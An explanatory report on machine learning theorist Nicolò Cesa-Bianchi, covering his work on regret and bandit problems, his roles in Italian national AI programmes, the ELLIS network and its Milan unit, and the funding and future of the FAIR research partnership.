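# Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, ELLIS Milan and the organization of Italian AI research

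## Cesa-Bianchi's career and the state of Italian AI research

Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi is an Italian computer scientist who works on the mathematics of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs improve by learning from data. He has been a full professor at the University of Milan since 2002. He also sits on the board of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers, co-founded its Milan unit, and became co-coordinator of one part of FAIR, Italy's national AI research partnership. Before his ELLIS and FAIR roles, he held several less visible advisory posts in Italy, while the government was trying to find out why a productive research community had so little economic effect.

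### Work in learning theory

Cesa-Bianchi took his master's degree (1988) and doctorate (1993) at the University of Milan. Since 2022 he has held a joint appointment at the Politecnico di Milano. On his homepage, he lists his current research subjects as online and statistical learning, sequential decision-making with applications to digital markets, and learning among several agents.

An online learning algorithm makes a series of decisions and sees the outcome of each before making the next. Suppose a program must follow one of ten weather forecasters every day for 100 days, and earns a point whenever that forecaster is right. The hardest version of the problem does not assume that future days will resemble past ones, so no algorithm can guarantee a high score. Theorists therefore compare the algorithm's score with that of the best fixed choice, the one forecaster who would have earned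 the most points if followed every day. The difference between the two scores is called regret. If the best forecaster was right on 60 days and the program earned 52 points, its regret is 8, or 0.08 per day. A good algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than the number of decisions, whatever the outcomes, so the average regret per decision shrinks towards zero.

One standard method gives every forecaster a weight, cuts the weight after each mistake, and picks a forecaster at random in proportion to the weights. With N forecasters and T rounds, its expected regret is at most √((T/2) ln N) when the weights are well tuned. For ten forecasters, this bound is about 10.7 after 100 rounds and about 107 after 10,000, so the bound per round falls from 0.107 to 0.011. *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, which Cesa-Bianchi co-wrote, is a monograph on such problems. A second monograph, *Regret Analysis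 of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, covers a harder case in which the program receives only the result of the option it chose. For example, a website that shows a visitor one advertisement gets no data on whether the visitor would have clicked on another. The program must therefore use some rounds to gather data on options that look inferior.

Cesa-Bianchi's CV of August 2023 lists him as president of the Association for Computational Learning from 2006 to 2009 and program co-chair of three conferences, the largest of which was NeurIPS 2018 in Montréal, one of the main annual meetings in machine learning. It also lists more than 100 conference and workshop papers, 50 journal papers and over 30,000 citations. By then he had supervised or co-supervised sixteen doctoral students and eleven postdoctoral researchers. He had also done a good deal of research evaluation,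 much of it outside Italy. He served for six years on a European Research Council panel for Advanced Grants, sat on an evaluation panel for the French institute INRIA, and from 2020 chaired the scientific advisory board of the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence. The Accademia dei Lincei elected him a corresponding fellow in 2023, in its section for mechanics and applications of mathematics, according to its profile *Cesa-Bianchi, Nicolò*.

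### National advisory posts

In 2018 Cesa-Bianchi joined the steering committee of the national AI laboratory of CINI, a consortium of Italian universities for computer science. The laboratory is a network of existing groups. According to CINI's *Il Laboratorio Nazionale Artificial Intelligence and Intelligent Systems*, it began in June 2018 with the backing of the security department of the prime minister's office and grew to 56 nodes with more than 1,100 tenured academics and researchers. It runs joint projects with companies, organizes Italian participation in European consortia and helps ministries with plans such as the national research programme and the national AI strategy. A CINI leaflet lists ten members of the steering committee, including Cesa-Bianchi, under the director, Rita Cucchiara of the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia.

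The laboratory presented a manifesto, *AI for Future Italy*, to two ministries in July 2020. It called for institutions, industry and researchers to work together, for priority to scientific research, especially its foundations, and for large long-term investments at national level. The manifesto expresses the laboratory's collective position, not necessarily Cesa-Bianchi's own words.

In 2019 he also belonged to a consulting group of the research ministry on AI, cybersecurity and robotics. This is probably the expert group that Dino Pedreschi, a colleague from Pisa, joined at about the same time, as Pisa24's *Il professor Dino Pedreschi nel gruppo di lavoro del MIUR sull’intelligenza artificiale* (2019) reported on 10 January. According to KDD Lab's *Dino Pedreschi in the Artificial Intelligence Expert Group*, its main task was to monitor and coordinate Italian AI resources to foster a European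 AI research center. In April 2020 the Ministero dell’Università e della Ricerca appointed experts, including an AI group under Cucchiara, to help define the national research programme for 2021–2027, but Cesa-Bianchi was not among them.

The steering committee for the national PhD in AI had more practical power. Cesa-Bianchi dates his membership from 2019, but the National Research Council (CNR) formally appointed the committee on 19 February 2020. Since the ministry had already assigned the money in the last months of 2019, the committee may well have started work before its formal appointment. According to CNR's *Chiamata aperta alle istituzione universitarie e agli enti di ricerca nazionali*, its task was to devise a strategy for doctoral training in AI and to overcome fragmentation. The committee settled on five linked doctoral courses with a common grounding in the foundations of AI.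 Each course has a lead university and a field of application: health, agriculture and environment, security, industry, or society.

The committee also chose which universities and research bodies could take part. They applied through an open call, and the committee ranked them by scientific quality, the resources they offered, the range of disciplines and geographical spread. Each course had room for up to eight full participants. The committee had less discretion over grants. Of the 194 grants in the first two intakes, the scheme reserved 40 for the five lead universities and 40 for the CNR. The ministry had tied another 29 to thirteen named universities, including two for the University of Milan. The committee could assign the remaining 85, or 44%.

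*Relazione Istruttoria per il Senato Accademico*, a briefing for the academic senate of the Università di Messina, one of the applicants, lists the costs of the grants. A three-year grant came to €74,890.95, including €7,671.65 for research and mobility and up to €9,421.44 for time abroad. The 194 grants together cost about €14.5 million. The CNR or the ministry paid half of each grant and the host institution had to pay the other half, so a university with no spare money could not take part.

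The research council said in a press release, Cnr's *Il dottorato nazionale in Intelligenza artificiale* (2020), that the programme was meant to keep Italy's best graduates in the country and attract talent from elsewhere. The programme has continued beyond its first two intakes. ANSA's *All'Università di Pisa proclamati i primi nove dottori in IA* (2025) reported the first nine doctorates in the "society" branch in February 2025. According to Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies' *National PhD in Artificial Intelligence*, 61 organizations are involved, and University of Pisa's *PhD Programme in Artificial Intelligence* is a call for the academic year 2026/27. These figures show that the programme has lasted, but not whether it kept people in Italy, because they don't cover where the graduates went to work.

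### The diagnosis of November 2021

The fullest official account of what was wrong with Italian AI is the Italian Government's *Strategic Programme on Artificial Intelligence 2022-2024* (2021), which three ministries drew up together. They began from a favourable view of the researchers, whose output they judged to be in line with that of comparable countries, and then named four weaknesses:

- Research groups were scattered and often too small to reach critical mass, and basic research had little public or private funding.
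- Few researchers came to Italy from abroad, although the country trained enough of its own.
- Women made up only 19.6% of AI researchers, in a 2020 survey of the CINI laboratory's members.
- Italy produced far fewer patents per paper than its European peers.

The ministries compared Italy with Germany, France and the United Kingdom. The figures below come from the January 2022 edition of the Italian Government's *National Strategic Programme on Artificial Intelligence*.

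| Indicator | Germany | France | UK | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on research and development, % of GDP (2019) | 3.17 | 2.19 | 1.76 | 1.45 |
| Government research spending, % of GDP (2019) | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Business research and development, % of GDP (2018) | 2.23 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 0.84 |
| AI researchers (2019) | 2,660 | 2,755 | 2,974 | 739 |
| AI publications (2019) | 5,310 | 3,352 | 6,645 | 3,374 |
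| Publications per AI researcher | 2.00 | 1.22 | 2.23 | 4.57 |
| Share of world patents divided by share of world publications | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

On these numbers, Italy published as much on AI as France with about a quarter of the researchers. This somewhat overstates Italy's productivity, because the ministries took the publication and researcher counts from different sources, and their count of 739 researchers is well below the 1,167 members of the CINI laboratory in the 2020 survey. Dividing by the larger number still gives 2.9 papers per researcher, more than in the other three countries, though the two counts are not exactly comparable because the laboratory's members are computer scientists of several kinds. The shortfall in business spending is harder to dispute, since Italian companies spent a smaller share of GDP on research than companies in any of the other three countries.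 Government spending was also low, but higher than in the UK.

Pay was part of the problem. Public research bodies in Italy had to follow the same salary rules as the rest of the public administration, and a doctoral researcher earned €15,343 a year, compared with €17,272 tax-free in the UK, €20,220 in France and €48,027 in Germany. The government's list of weaknesses mentions the small number of arrivals but omits departures. Later, when discussing remedies, the government blamed insecure contracts and slow promotion for pushing Italian talent towards countries with better prospects.

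The ministries valued the private AI market in Italy at €300 million in 2020. This was about 3% of the European market, while Italy accounted for about 12% of European GDP. The figure measures company sales, so it is only indirect evidence about research, but it helps explain the small number of patents and private research posts.

The ministries counted the national PhD among the country's assets, with 200 grants on a budget of €16 million, or €80,000 each. This is slightly above the Messina figure and looks like a rounding up of the same scheme. The ministries thanked nine people for their work on the programme, who together formed an advisory working group. *Intelligenza Artificiale, nasce il Gruppo di Lavoro sulla Strategia Nazionale* (2021) reported the group's creation in July of that year. Cesa-Bianchi was not one of the nine, but he helped to run the CINI laboratory with three of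 them, Cucchiara, Barbara Caputo and Fosca Giannotti.

Later governments have replaced the document. AgID (2024), the state agency for digital administration, published a strategy for 2024–2026 that a committee of fourteen experts had drafted. In May 2026 the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri (2026) took up another revision, because the law requires a newly approved strategy at least every two years.

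### Money from the recovery plan

Governo Italiano's *Programma strategico Intelligenza Artificiale 2022-2024* (2021) set out 24 measures but no overall budget for them. Its comparison with other countries lists declared government investment in AI of €5 billion for Germany and €3 billion for France, but the entry for Italy refers the reader to the outcome of the plan itself. For the research measures, the Italian text gives only "possible" sources of funding, most of which are lines of the PNRR.

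The PNRR, Italy's National Recovery and Resilience Plan, lists the reforms and investments for which the country receives money from the European Union's post-pandemic recovery fund. Italy was the fund's largest recipient, and Grey Dynamics' *AI Italian programme can improve EU strategic autonomy?* puts the amount at €191.5 billion. The plan covers far more than research. Its money is temporary, so it can pay for a project, a doctoral grant or a fixed-term contract, but a permanent salary needs another source once the plan ends.

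Very little of the research money was set aside for AI. AI groups would have to compete with other fields for the €430 million and €600 million that the government cited for doctorates, and for the €600 million for projects by young researchers. One exception was €1.61 billion for large partnerships between universities, research centers and companies. The government planned at least ten partnerships and expected fifteen, with one reserved for AI. If fifteen partnerships shared the money equally, each would get about €107 million, nearly seven times the national PhD's entire budget. The government intended this money to fund its main remedy for scattered research, a central hub with specialized groups, or spokes, around the country.

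## ELLIS and its Milan unit

ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, grew out of an open letter that leading machine learning researchers published on 24 April 2018. ELLIS (2018) said that Europe was "not keeping up" because many of the best laboratories and places to do a doctorate were in North America, and North America and China were investing far more. The founders also worried that universities everywhere were struggling to keep their best people, because industry now did much of the basic research, paid more and gave its researchers a good deal of freedom. Most of the leading companies were American or Chinese, and some had opened laboratories next to Europe's strongest departments, so researchers could move to industry without leaving Europe.

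The founders proposed an intergovernmental organization much larger than the network that exists today. It would follow the model of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, with permanent posts and its own laboratories in the member countries. Each laboratory would need about €100 million for infrastructure and an annual budget rising to €30 million within ten years. The host country would pay for the infrastructure and running costs. The founders thought Europe had enough money for AI research but found it extremely hard to attract outstanding people, who would come only for secure jobs with good pay and academic freedom. Because they considered existing funding structures too slow, they planned to begin with two cheaper steps, a fellowship program and joint supervision of doctoral students.

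The ELLIS society was founded in Montréal on 6 December 2018, and ELLIS (2018) named Cesa-Bianchi among the founders. By September 2020 the society had launched 30 research units at existing institutions, according to ELLIS (2021). A unit is a local group of researchers, usually at universities that already employ them. ELLIS institutes are large, independent laboratories that need long-term support from a national government, and they have taken longer to set up. There are only two, one in Tübingen, which started work in 2023, and one in Finland, which opened in 2025.

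### How the network works

Anyone with a doctorate in the field, a record of publishing regularly in top venues and a connection to Europe can apply to join ELLIS. Two members must endorse the applicant, and neither may share the applicant's nationality or work in the same country. ELLIS had 1,942 members at the end of 2025, 39% of whom belonged to a unit or institute.

Fellows and Scholars rank above ordinary members. Fellows are established senior researchers, and Scholars are typically assistant professors within ten years of their doctorate. Directors of units and research programs nominate candidates, expert reviewers score them, and a selection committee and the ELLIS board make the final decision. In the 2024 round, 161 of 240 nominees were selected. ELLIS had 408 Fellows and 153 Scholars in 2025, and its *Strengthening Europe's Leadership in AI through Research Excellence* has since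 reported a combined total of 701, as well as 52 sites in 21 countries.

The sixteen research programs connect researchers in different countries who work on the same subject, mainly through workshops. The doctoral program creates closer ties, because two research groups share a student. On its standard track, a student has supervisors in two countries and spends at least six months with the second supervisor. Most students enter through a yearly central call, but a member can also nominate a candidate who has published a first-author paper in a leading venue. At the time of the 2025 report, the program had 431 doctoral students and six postdoctoral researchers.

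### What a unit pays and what it receives

ELLIS's *Call for Proposals* (2025) requires a new unit to have at least five research group leaders, three of them Fellows, Scholars or people clearly at that level, and a budget of at least €1.5 million a year. At least €500,000 of this is for the salaries of permanent researchers and €1 million is for the rest of the team, travel and similar costs. The host institutions supply premises and technical services and appoint a coordinator, preferably at least half-time. ELLIS's guidelines for applicants require the legal head of each institution to sign a commitment for at least five years. Three or more Fellows from other countries then review the proposal. These are the 2025 terms, and Milan may have joined on different ones.

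ELLIS does not give a unit a budget in return, nor do its terms promise a grant, a post or computing time. The unit pays ELLIS €20,000 a year or contributes in kind. The €1.5 million need not be new money, since a unit can build on an existing organization and include funds from industry and public agencies.

A unit gains recognition from outside review, a say in choosing Fellows and Scholars, and contacts for European bids. Those contacts can be valuable. ELLIOT, a €25 million EU project to build open AI models that handle text, video and sensor data, has 13 ELLIS units among its partners. Groups this strong might have found one another anyway, and membership does not guarantee a place in such projects. Milan is not among the ELLIS sites listed for ELLIOT, though Modena and Trento are.

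Three earlier EU projects also built on the network:

- ELISE ran from November 2020 to October 2023 and funded doctoral and postdoctoral training, a Fellows program, workshops and open calls for small companies, according to the University of Milan's *European Learning and Intelligent Systems Excellence (ELISE)*.
- ELSA began in 2022 and funds research on safe and secure AI, technology development by small companies, and travel between research groups.
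- ELIAS runs from September 2023 to August 2027 and funds research on AI for sustainability, including ways to cut computing costs, as well as exchanges for young researchers.

Cesa-Bianchi is the University of Milan's scientific lead for ELISE and, according to the university's *European Lighthouse of AI for Sustainability (ELIAS)*, for ELIAS too. The university attributes twelve publications to ELISE and four to ELIAS. Each partner's funding can be modest. An equal split of ELIAS's €11 million among its 35 partners would give each about €314,000 over four years, roughly the cost of four grants in Italy's national AI doctorate.

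### The Milan unit

Bocconi, the University of Milan, Milano-Bicocca and the Politecnico presented their joint ELLIS unit at Milan City Hall on 17 November 2021. That month, the Italian government identified scattered research groups as a national weakness. Although the four universities could not merge their departments, they could apply to ELLIS as one group.

According to the University of Milano-Bicocca's *Artificial intelligence that unites* (2021), the unit began with four lines of research: interactive machine learning, neural networks and deep learning, health and computational biology, and natural language analysis. Interactive machine learning, Cesa-Bianchi's own field, concerns algorithms that learn from an environment while acting in it. ELLIS's *Milan* page now lists a wider range of topics, including game theory, statistical learning and computational social science.

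Each university supplied one coordinator. Cesa-Bianchi represented the University of Milan, Nicola Gatti the Politecnico, Gabriella Pasi Milano-Bicocca, and Riccardo Zecchina, a theoretical physicist, Bocconi. They agreed to lead the unit in turn, with Cesa-Bianchi as director for the first year. It is unclear whether they did. ELLIS still listed him as the only director in its report on 2025, but the unit's own program for a November 2025 meeting includes a round table with its "Co-Directors". The plural suggests that he is now one of several co-directors, although the program does not name them.

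Politecnico di Milano's *The ELLIS Unit, Milan* describes the unit as the largest in Italy, with 7 fellows, 3 scholars and 37 members. ELLIS counted 36 members at the end of 2025, so the 37 probably include the fellows and scholars. Only Paris, Amsterdam and Lausanne had more members, and Delft had the same number. The table uses ELLIS's figures for the five Italian units.

| Unit | Established | Members, 2025 | Institutions | Main subjects |
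|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | October 2021 | 36 | Bocconi, University of Milan, Milano-Bicocca, Politecnico di Milano | Interactive and statistical learning, health, language |
| Trento | February 2023 | 24 | University of Trento, Fondazione Bruno Kessler | Computer vision, remote sensing, language |
| Genoa | September 2020 | 18 | University of Genoa, Italian Institute of Technology | Learning theory, robotics, health |
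| Modena | September 2020 | 14 | University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, University of Florence, CINECA | Computer vision, large-scale AI, health |
| Turin | September 2020 | 9 | Politecnico di Torino, University of Torino, ISI Foundation, LINKS Foundation | Computer vision, federated learning, trustworthy AI |

The number of members is a poor guide to a unit's strength, because directors choose whom to admit. The unit in Alicante has one member, and she is vice president of the ELLIS board. What their partners contribute is a more useful basis for comparing the Italian units. Modena, which Rita Cucchiara directs, has computing support from CINECA, the Italian universities' supercomputing consortium, and ELLIS renewed the unit in 2026 for another five years, according to the Modena ELLIS Unit. Trento coordinates ELIAS. Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *Artificial intelligence, Trentino unit of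 Ellis started* (2023) reported that one of Trento's university departments had set money aside to host researchers from abroad by the time the unit opened. Genoa is the closest to Milan in subject, since researchers at both have a strong interest in learning theory.

Milan's recent activities have mostly been scientific meetings. In February 2025 the city hosted ALT, a conference on the theory of learning algorithms. On 17 November the unit held a day of talks and posters at Milano-Bicocca, sponsored by ReGAInS, a project of the university's computer science department. Each of the four universities presented its research, and Fosca Giannotti spoke about the EU's AI strategy. The program lists 20 posters, nine of them on papers from the main NeurIPS conference. Several deal with regret and other problems of sequential decision-making, and others cover intensive care, brain injury and information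 retrieval. Outsiders could also take part, so the posters do not measure the unit's output. ELLIS announced a workshop between the unit and RIKEN AIP, a Japanese AI research center, to be held at the University of Milan on 7 and 8 May 2026 as part of ELIAS.

### Cesa-Bianchi's wider European work

Cesa-Bianchi has sat on the ELLIS board since 2022. In 2025 the society confirmed him for a two-year term on a new board of nine members, each from a different country. The board sets strategy and makes the final decision on new units.

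He also leads the selection of Fellows and Scholars. According to ELLIS's *Organisation* page, Giulia Clerici, who coordinates the Milan unit, also coordinates this work. This may be his most influential job in the network, because a new unit normally needs three people at Fellow or Scholar level, so decisions about individuals also affect which places can join. In the 2025 round, ELLIS received 360 nominations, one and a half times as many as the year before, and 31% of them came with proposals for new units.

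Cesa-Bianchi directs the research program on Interactive Learning and Interventional Representations with Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich and Bernhard Schölkopf of Tübingen. The program began in January 2019 and has 19 members. Its subject is the difference between observing that two things occur together and knowing what would happen if someone changed one of them. For example, a shop may see high sales on days with high prices because it raises prices when demand is strong. An algorithm that learned only from those records might wrongly predict that raising prices increases sales. The researchers combine models of cause and effect with algorithms that learn by acting, so that a system can make reliable decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. They held a workshop on the subject in Copenhagen in December 2025.

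His part in launching the Catalan unit appears to have been small. Publicnow (2024) reported that he attended its public presentation in July 2024 as a member of the ELLIS board, but did not mention any role in setting it up. By then the unit, which brought together 23 researchers from nine institutions, had existed for over a year. He had a more sustained role abroad as chair of the Finnish AI center's advisory board.

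### Posts, doctoral places and joint work

An obvious objection to ELLIS is that it labels existing groups without adding posts or computing power. The objection is largely right about posts. ELLIS gives no figure for research jobs its units have created, and the rules leave host institutions to find the salaries. Its members held 217 European Research Council grants at the end of 2025, but a network that selects successful researchers would have many such grants anyway. Eleven members won the council's Starting Grants for younger researchers that year, and none represented Italy.

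The doctoral program is better evidence in the network's favor. For the latest intake, about 4,500 people registered and 2,111 completed an application, according to ELLIS (2026). In 2025 the program took on 103 students, 74 of them through the central call. Individual supervisors hire the students, so many of these places would probably have existed without ELLIS, but the supervisors could choose from a much larger pool of applicants.

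Italians make up 9% of students in the program, and Italy ranks second after Germany as the location of a student's main institution. But it is not among the ten most common countries for the second institution, where students go on exchange. Italian groups therefore recruit well through ELLIS but receive few of its visiting students.

Joint papers are harder to interpret. Members from different countries wrote almost 1,600 papers together in 2025, far more than in 2018. But membership grew sevenfold between 2019 and 2025, so the count would have risen even if nobody had changed how they worked. ELLIS's examples for Milan are two papers by the same seven authors, including Cesa-Bianchi and Yishay Mansour of Tel Aviv. The papers show that members of the Milan and Tel Aviv units work together, but not that ELLIS brought them together.

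Other results depended more on the network. Twenty researchers at eleven institutions studied whether language models can replace human judges, and the idea for the study came from discussions at a 2024 ELLIS workshop. EU projects have also paid for people to move between groups. ELSA supported 90 research visits, and ELIAS funded over 6,400 days of exchange for 73 people, an average of nearly three months each.

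Access to computing power still depends on the host institution. The Finnish ELLIS institute has public and private funding and access to LUMI, a European supercomputer. This arrangement is close to what the ELLIS founders wanted in 2018. Italy has five ELLIS units but no institute, so the Milan researchers must rely on their universities and outside grants for computers and positions.

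## FAIR and Cesa-Bianchi's part in it

FAIR (Future Artificial Intelligence Research) is the partnership that received the PNRR money reserved for AI. The National Research Council (CNR) coordinates it, and 25 institutions and companies launched it in Pisa in March 2023. The partners presented it as the Italian AI community's response to the government's 2021 program, and they agreed that Italian research was too scattered. In their proposal, *Future Artificial Intelligence Research*, which the research ministry (MUR) published, they wrote that many groups worked "individually or in small constellations" and so could not reach critical mass.

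The partners' remedy was a shared program of basic research, with money for outside groups, exchanges between laboratories and joint supervision of doctoral students. To keep Italian researchers in the country and attract others from abroad, they planned fixed-term research posts, fellowships and doctoral grants, with quotas for southern institutions and for gender balance. Their scientific argument was that organizations used AI mostly where mistakes did little harm, while hospitals and public offices held back because they did not trust it. The partners thought only new fundamental research could change this.

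### Hub, spokes and cascade calls

The hub manages the grant and answers to the ministry. According to Sapienza's *Delibera CdA n. 307* (2022), the partners first planned it as a consortium company, but by September 2022 they had chosen a participatory foundation, a non-profit body to which members contribute. The hub's seat is at the CNR's research campus in Pisa. Ten spokes carry out the research, each with a lead institution and usually one or two affiliated partners.

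| Spoke | Theme | What the systems should do | Lead institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-centered AI | Develop together with the people who use them | University of Pisa |
| 2 | Integrative AI | Combine different AI methods | Fondazione Bruno Kessler |
| 3 | Resilient AI | Work in noisy, uncertain conditions | Campus Bio-Medico, Rome |
| 4 | Adaptive AI | Learn and act as conditions change | Politecnico di Milano |
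| 5 | High-quality AI | Meet the standards for safety-critical uses | Sapienza, Rome |
| 6 | Symbiotic AI | Collaborate well with people | University of Bari |
| 7 | Edge and exascale AI | Run on tiny devices and on supercomputers | Politecnico di Torino |
| 8 | Pervasive AI | Operate in many social settings | University of Bologna |
| 9 | Green-aware AI | Take account of environmental costs | University of Calabria |
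| 10 | Bio-socio-cognitive AI | Imitate principles of biological systems | Italian Institute of Technology, with the University of Catania |

The table follows the ministry's list. Naples seems to have taken over Spoke 3 by the time the foundation began work, since Fondazione Bruno Kessler names Naples among the ten locations and counts only one spoke in Rome.

Because ten separate programs could easily have reproduced the old fragmentation, the partners added seven transversal projects, in which several spokes work on one problem. Five cover law and ethics, vision and language, reasoning, the autonomy of robots and other systems, and data. The other two cover the theory of machine learning and learning that continues over time.

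The spokes use cascade calls to pass part of the grant to companies and universities outside the partnership. In Spoke 2, for example, nine companies won grants, and the universities of Udine and Padua ran research projects, according to the program of a meeting held by Fondazione Bruno Kessler (2025). Other winners worked on a hat for visually impaired people, the diagnosis of blood clots in the lung and an automated agent for booking hotels. The calls brought more of the country into FAIR, but spreading money over many small projects does little to build critical mass.

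### What the grant amounts to

FAIR cost €122.0 million in total, of which the ministry granted €114.5 million, or €38.2 million a year over the three years from January 2023 to December 2025. About 40% of the grant, €45.4 million, went to cascade calls. That left €69.1 million, or about €23.0 million a year. If the ten spokes had shared this equally and the hub had cost nothing, each would have had about €2.3 million a year, somewhat more than the €1.5 million that ELLIS now requires of a new unit.

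The amount per person depends on who is counted as a researcher. At the launch, CNR reported 350 researchers from the partner institutions and planned to add 150 fixed-term researchers and 100 doctoral students. *FAIR*, a page by the Bologna language research group DISI UniBo NLP, gives a total of more than 1,000. The calculations below assume equal shares and a constant number of people over the three years.

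| Money counted | People | Per person over three years | Per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grant | 350 | €327,000 | €109,000 |
| Grant without cascade calls | 350 | €197,000 | €66,000 |
| Grant without cascade calls | 600 | €115,000 | €38,000 |
| Grant without cascade calls | 1,000 | €69,000 | €23,000 |

The third row is probably the fairest estimate, because the grant had to support the new recruits as well as the 350 people already in post. The money also covered equipment, travel and administration, so the estimate doesn't measure pay. At the national doctorate's rate of about €75,000 each, 100 doctoral places would have cost €7.5 million, a small part of the total.

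### Spoke 4 and Cesa-Bianchi's role

Spoke 4 studies systems that must adjust to a changing environment. Its members are the Politecnico di Milano, which leads it, and Bocconi. Politecnico di Milano's *FAIR* sets out three lines of research:

- What can theory guarantee about a system that keeps learning while conditions change?
- Why does the training of neural networks work so well? Training is a search for the lowest point in a landscape with many valleys, and the usual methods could in principle get stuck in a poor one.
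- Which regularities in an environment make stronger guarantees possible?

The Politecnico names Nicola Gatti as the spoke's coordinator. In his CV of August 2023 (*Nicolò Antonio Cesa-Bianchi*, Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei), Cesa-Bianchi describes himself as the spoke's co-coordinator since 2023. Both descriptions can be correct if Gatti represents the lead institution and both men direct the research, but it is unclear how they divide the work. They already knew each other well as two of the four original coordinators of the ELLIS unit in Milan.

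The University of Milan, Cesa-Bianchi's main employer, is not on the ministry's list of partners. He probably joined FAIR through his joint post at the Politecnico, which began in 2022 in the department where Gatti works. This is an inference, but the dates fit, and he listed both universities as his affiliations in a FAIR-funded paper of May 2023. He also helped run the AI laboratory of CINI, which worked with the CNR on the project. That connection might explain an invitation to take part, but would less easily explain a leading role in a spoke that belongs to the Politecnico and Bocconi.

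### Learning from partial feedback

*On the Minimax Regret for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (Eldowa, Cesari and colleagues, May 2023) is a good example of the spoke's third line of research. In the two standard problems in Cesa-Bianchi's field, a program sees either every option's result or only that of the option it chose. The paper covers problems between these two, in which one result sometimes reveals a few others, and the program can use this extra information to reduce its regret.

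Suppose a website has 100 advertisements in 20 groups of five, and showing one reveals how all five in its group would have done. The important quantity is the independence number, α, which is the largest number of advertisements that reveal nothing about one another. Here α is 20, one from each group. It would be 1 if showing any advertisement revealed all 100 results, and 100 if each advertisement revealed only its own.

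With K options and T rounds, the best earlier upper bound on regret grew in proportion to √(αT ln K). Researchers knew that the logarithm was necessary when every result was visible but not when only one was, yet this bound included it in both cases. The new bound grows in proportion to √(αT(1 + ln(K/α))), so the logarithm shrinks to zero as feedback becomes scarcer. For the website, the factor multiplying √(αT) falls from about 2.1 to 1.6, and with no shared feedback it would fall to 1. Ignoring constant factors, the new bound after 10,000 visitors is about 720 with the groups and 1,000 without them.

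The algorithm keeps a probability for each option. Because it observes only some of the losses, it divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it, which makes the estimates correct on average. A loss that it had a one-in-four chance of observing, for example, counts four times. It then shifts probability towards the options with low estimated losses, with a penalty that stops it from committing too soon. The researchers' main innovation was adjusting the shape of this penalty to α. They also showed how to run the algorithm without knowing α in advance, and proved that some logarithmic factor is unavoidable whenever α is smaller than K. Their upper and lower bounds did not quite match, and they left closing the gap as an open problem.

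All three of Cesa-Bianchi's co-authors were his current or former doctoral students. One, Tommaso Cesari, had by then moved to the University of Ottawa.

It is hard to say how much of such work exists because of FAIR. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* dealt with related problems long before the project began, and researchers often combine several grants. *No-Regret Learning in Bilateral Trade via Global Budget Balance* (2023), which concerns trade between a buyer and a seller, acknowledges partial support from FAIR. Three of its four authors also had funding from other Italian or European projects, including ELIAS.

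### The Rome conference and FAIR's results

FAIR held its general conference in Rome from 10 to 12 December 2025. Fondazione FAIR's *Preliminary Agenda* lists Cesa-Bianchi twice. On the first morning he was on the opening panel, "AI for the future of Italy", which the news agency ANSA was to stream live. The other speakers included the head of the state's digital agency, a government undersecretary and Rita Cucchiara. The next day he was due to give a talk, "Regret, Games and Boosting: a Reverie of Gambles and Bounds". Boosting combines many predictors that are only slightly better than guessing into an accurate one. Gatti spoke on game theory and persuasion in the same session.

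The last day began with a discussion of FAIR after the PNRR. The six speakers included Gatti and the foundation's president and program manager, but not Cesa-Bianchi.

Roberto Navigli of Sapienza presented Minerva, the best-known result on show, which Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *AI for the future of Italy* (2025) describes as the first native Italian large language model. In Trentino, researchers used methods from Spoke 2 to predict tourist flows and recommend measures such as more parking, and made the results available to public administrations elsewhere in Italy. Six teams pitched their projects to investors. These are useful products, but most were still at an early stage. Paolo Traverso, who leads Spoke 2, complained at the conference that "Italy is full of pilot projects" and that people were reluctant to move beyond experiments.

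### After the recovery plan

Temporary funding tends to create temporary posts, and FAIR's sustainability plan did little to prevent this. The plan was mainly about keeping the hub running. An innovation manager would write a technology transfer plan, the hub would offer services under a business plan, and a scientific committee would help win new Italian and European projects. More than 90 companies sent letters of support. The partners promised to promote young researchers' careers in universities, public bodies and companies, but they did not commit to any permanent posts.

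The hub has survived the project's original end date, and its legal form allows further work, because the foundation's purpose covers PNRR projects and "any subsequent funding", according to Politecnico di Milano's *Fondazione FAIR*. Its members' contributions are small, however. Università di Bologna budgeted €40,000 for the founding and at most €30,000 a year until 2026. CNR (2024) authorized payments up to the same year, and Sapienza's *Contributo al Fondo di Gestione Fondazione FAIR* (2025), a board paper from November, dealt with a further contribution. Even if all 25 partners paid €30,000, the hub would have only €750,000 a year, about 2% of the annual value of its old grant.

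MUR's *Decreto Direttoriale n. 1745* (2025) allowed the partnerships to extend their PNRR-funded work and spending until 30 April 2026 at the latest. The government has also set aside €150 million for each of 2027 and 2028 to support partnerships and similar bodies after the PNRR. Under MUR's *Decreto Ministeriale n. 398* (2025), partnerships of FAIR's type can receive up to €40 million a year between them and up to €15 million each. If fifteen partnerships, the number the government expected in 2021, shared the €40 million equally, each would get about €2.7 million a year, or 7% of what FAIR had before. Even the maximum of €15 million would be less than 40%.

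The ministry will score each hub out of 22 points. For 2027, a hub can earn up to 8 by spending its old grant, apart from staff costs, and up to 4 by raising money elsewhere. Hiring research staff with the old grant earns up to 2, but keeping them earns none. A hub with at least 10 points is guaranteed €1 million and may get more. Recipients must add their own money, at least 10% in 2027 and 30% in 2028.

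The first scores depend on each hub's position on 31 December 2026, and the ministry has until 30 June 2027 to choose the recipients. A partnership that stopped spending PNRR money in April 2026 may therefore wait fourteen months for replacement funding.

In the meantime, FAIR's researchers can compete for other grants. MUR's *Piano triennale della ricerca 2026-2028* (2026) introduced two kinds, one for basic research and one for applied projects with companies. Both give priority to AI, quantum technology, supercomputing, cybersecurity and health. The ministry also expects the PNRR partnerships to bid directly for EU money, and the Rome conference included a session on the EU's next research calls.

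Italy has authorized €20 million a year for the running costs of AI4I, a state institute in Turin for AI and its industrial uses, according to the institute's *Bilancio 2024* (2025). FAIR has no comparable guarantee.

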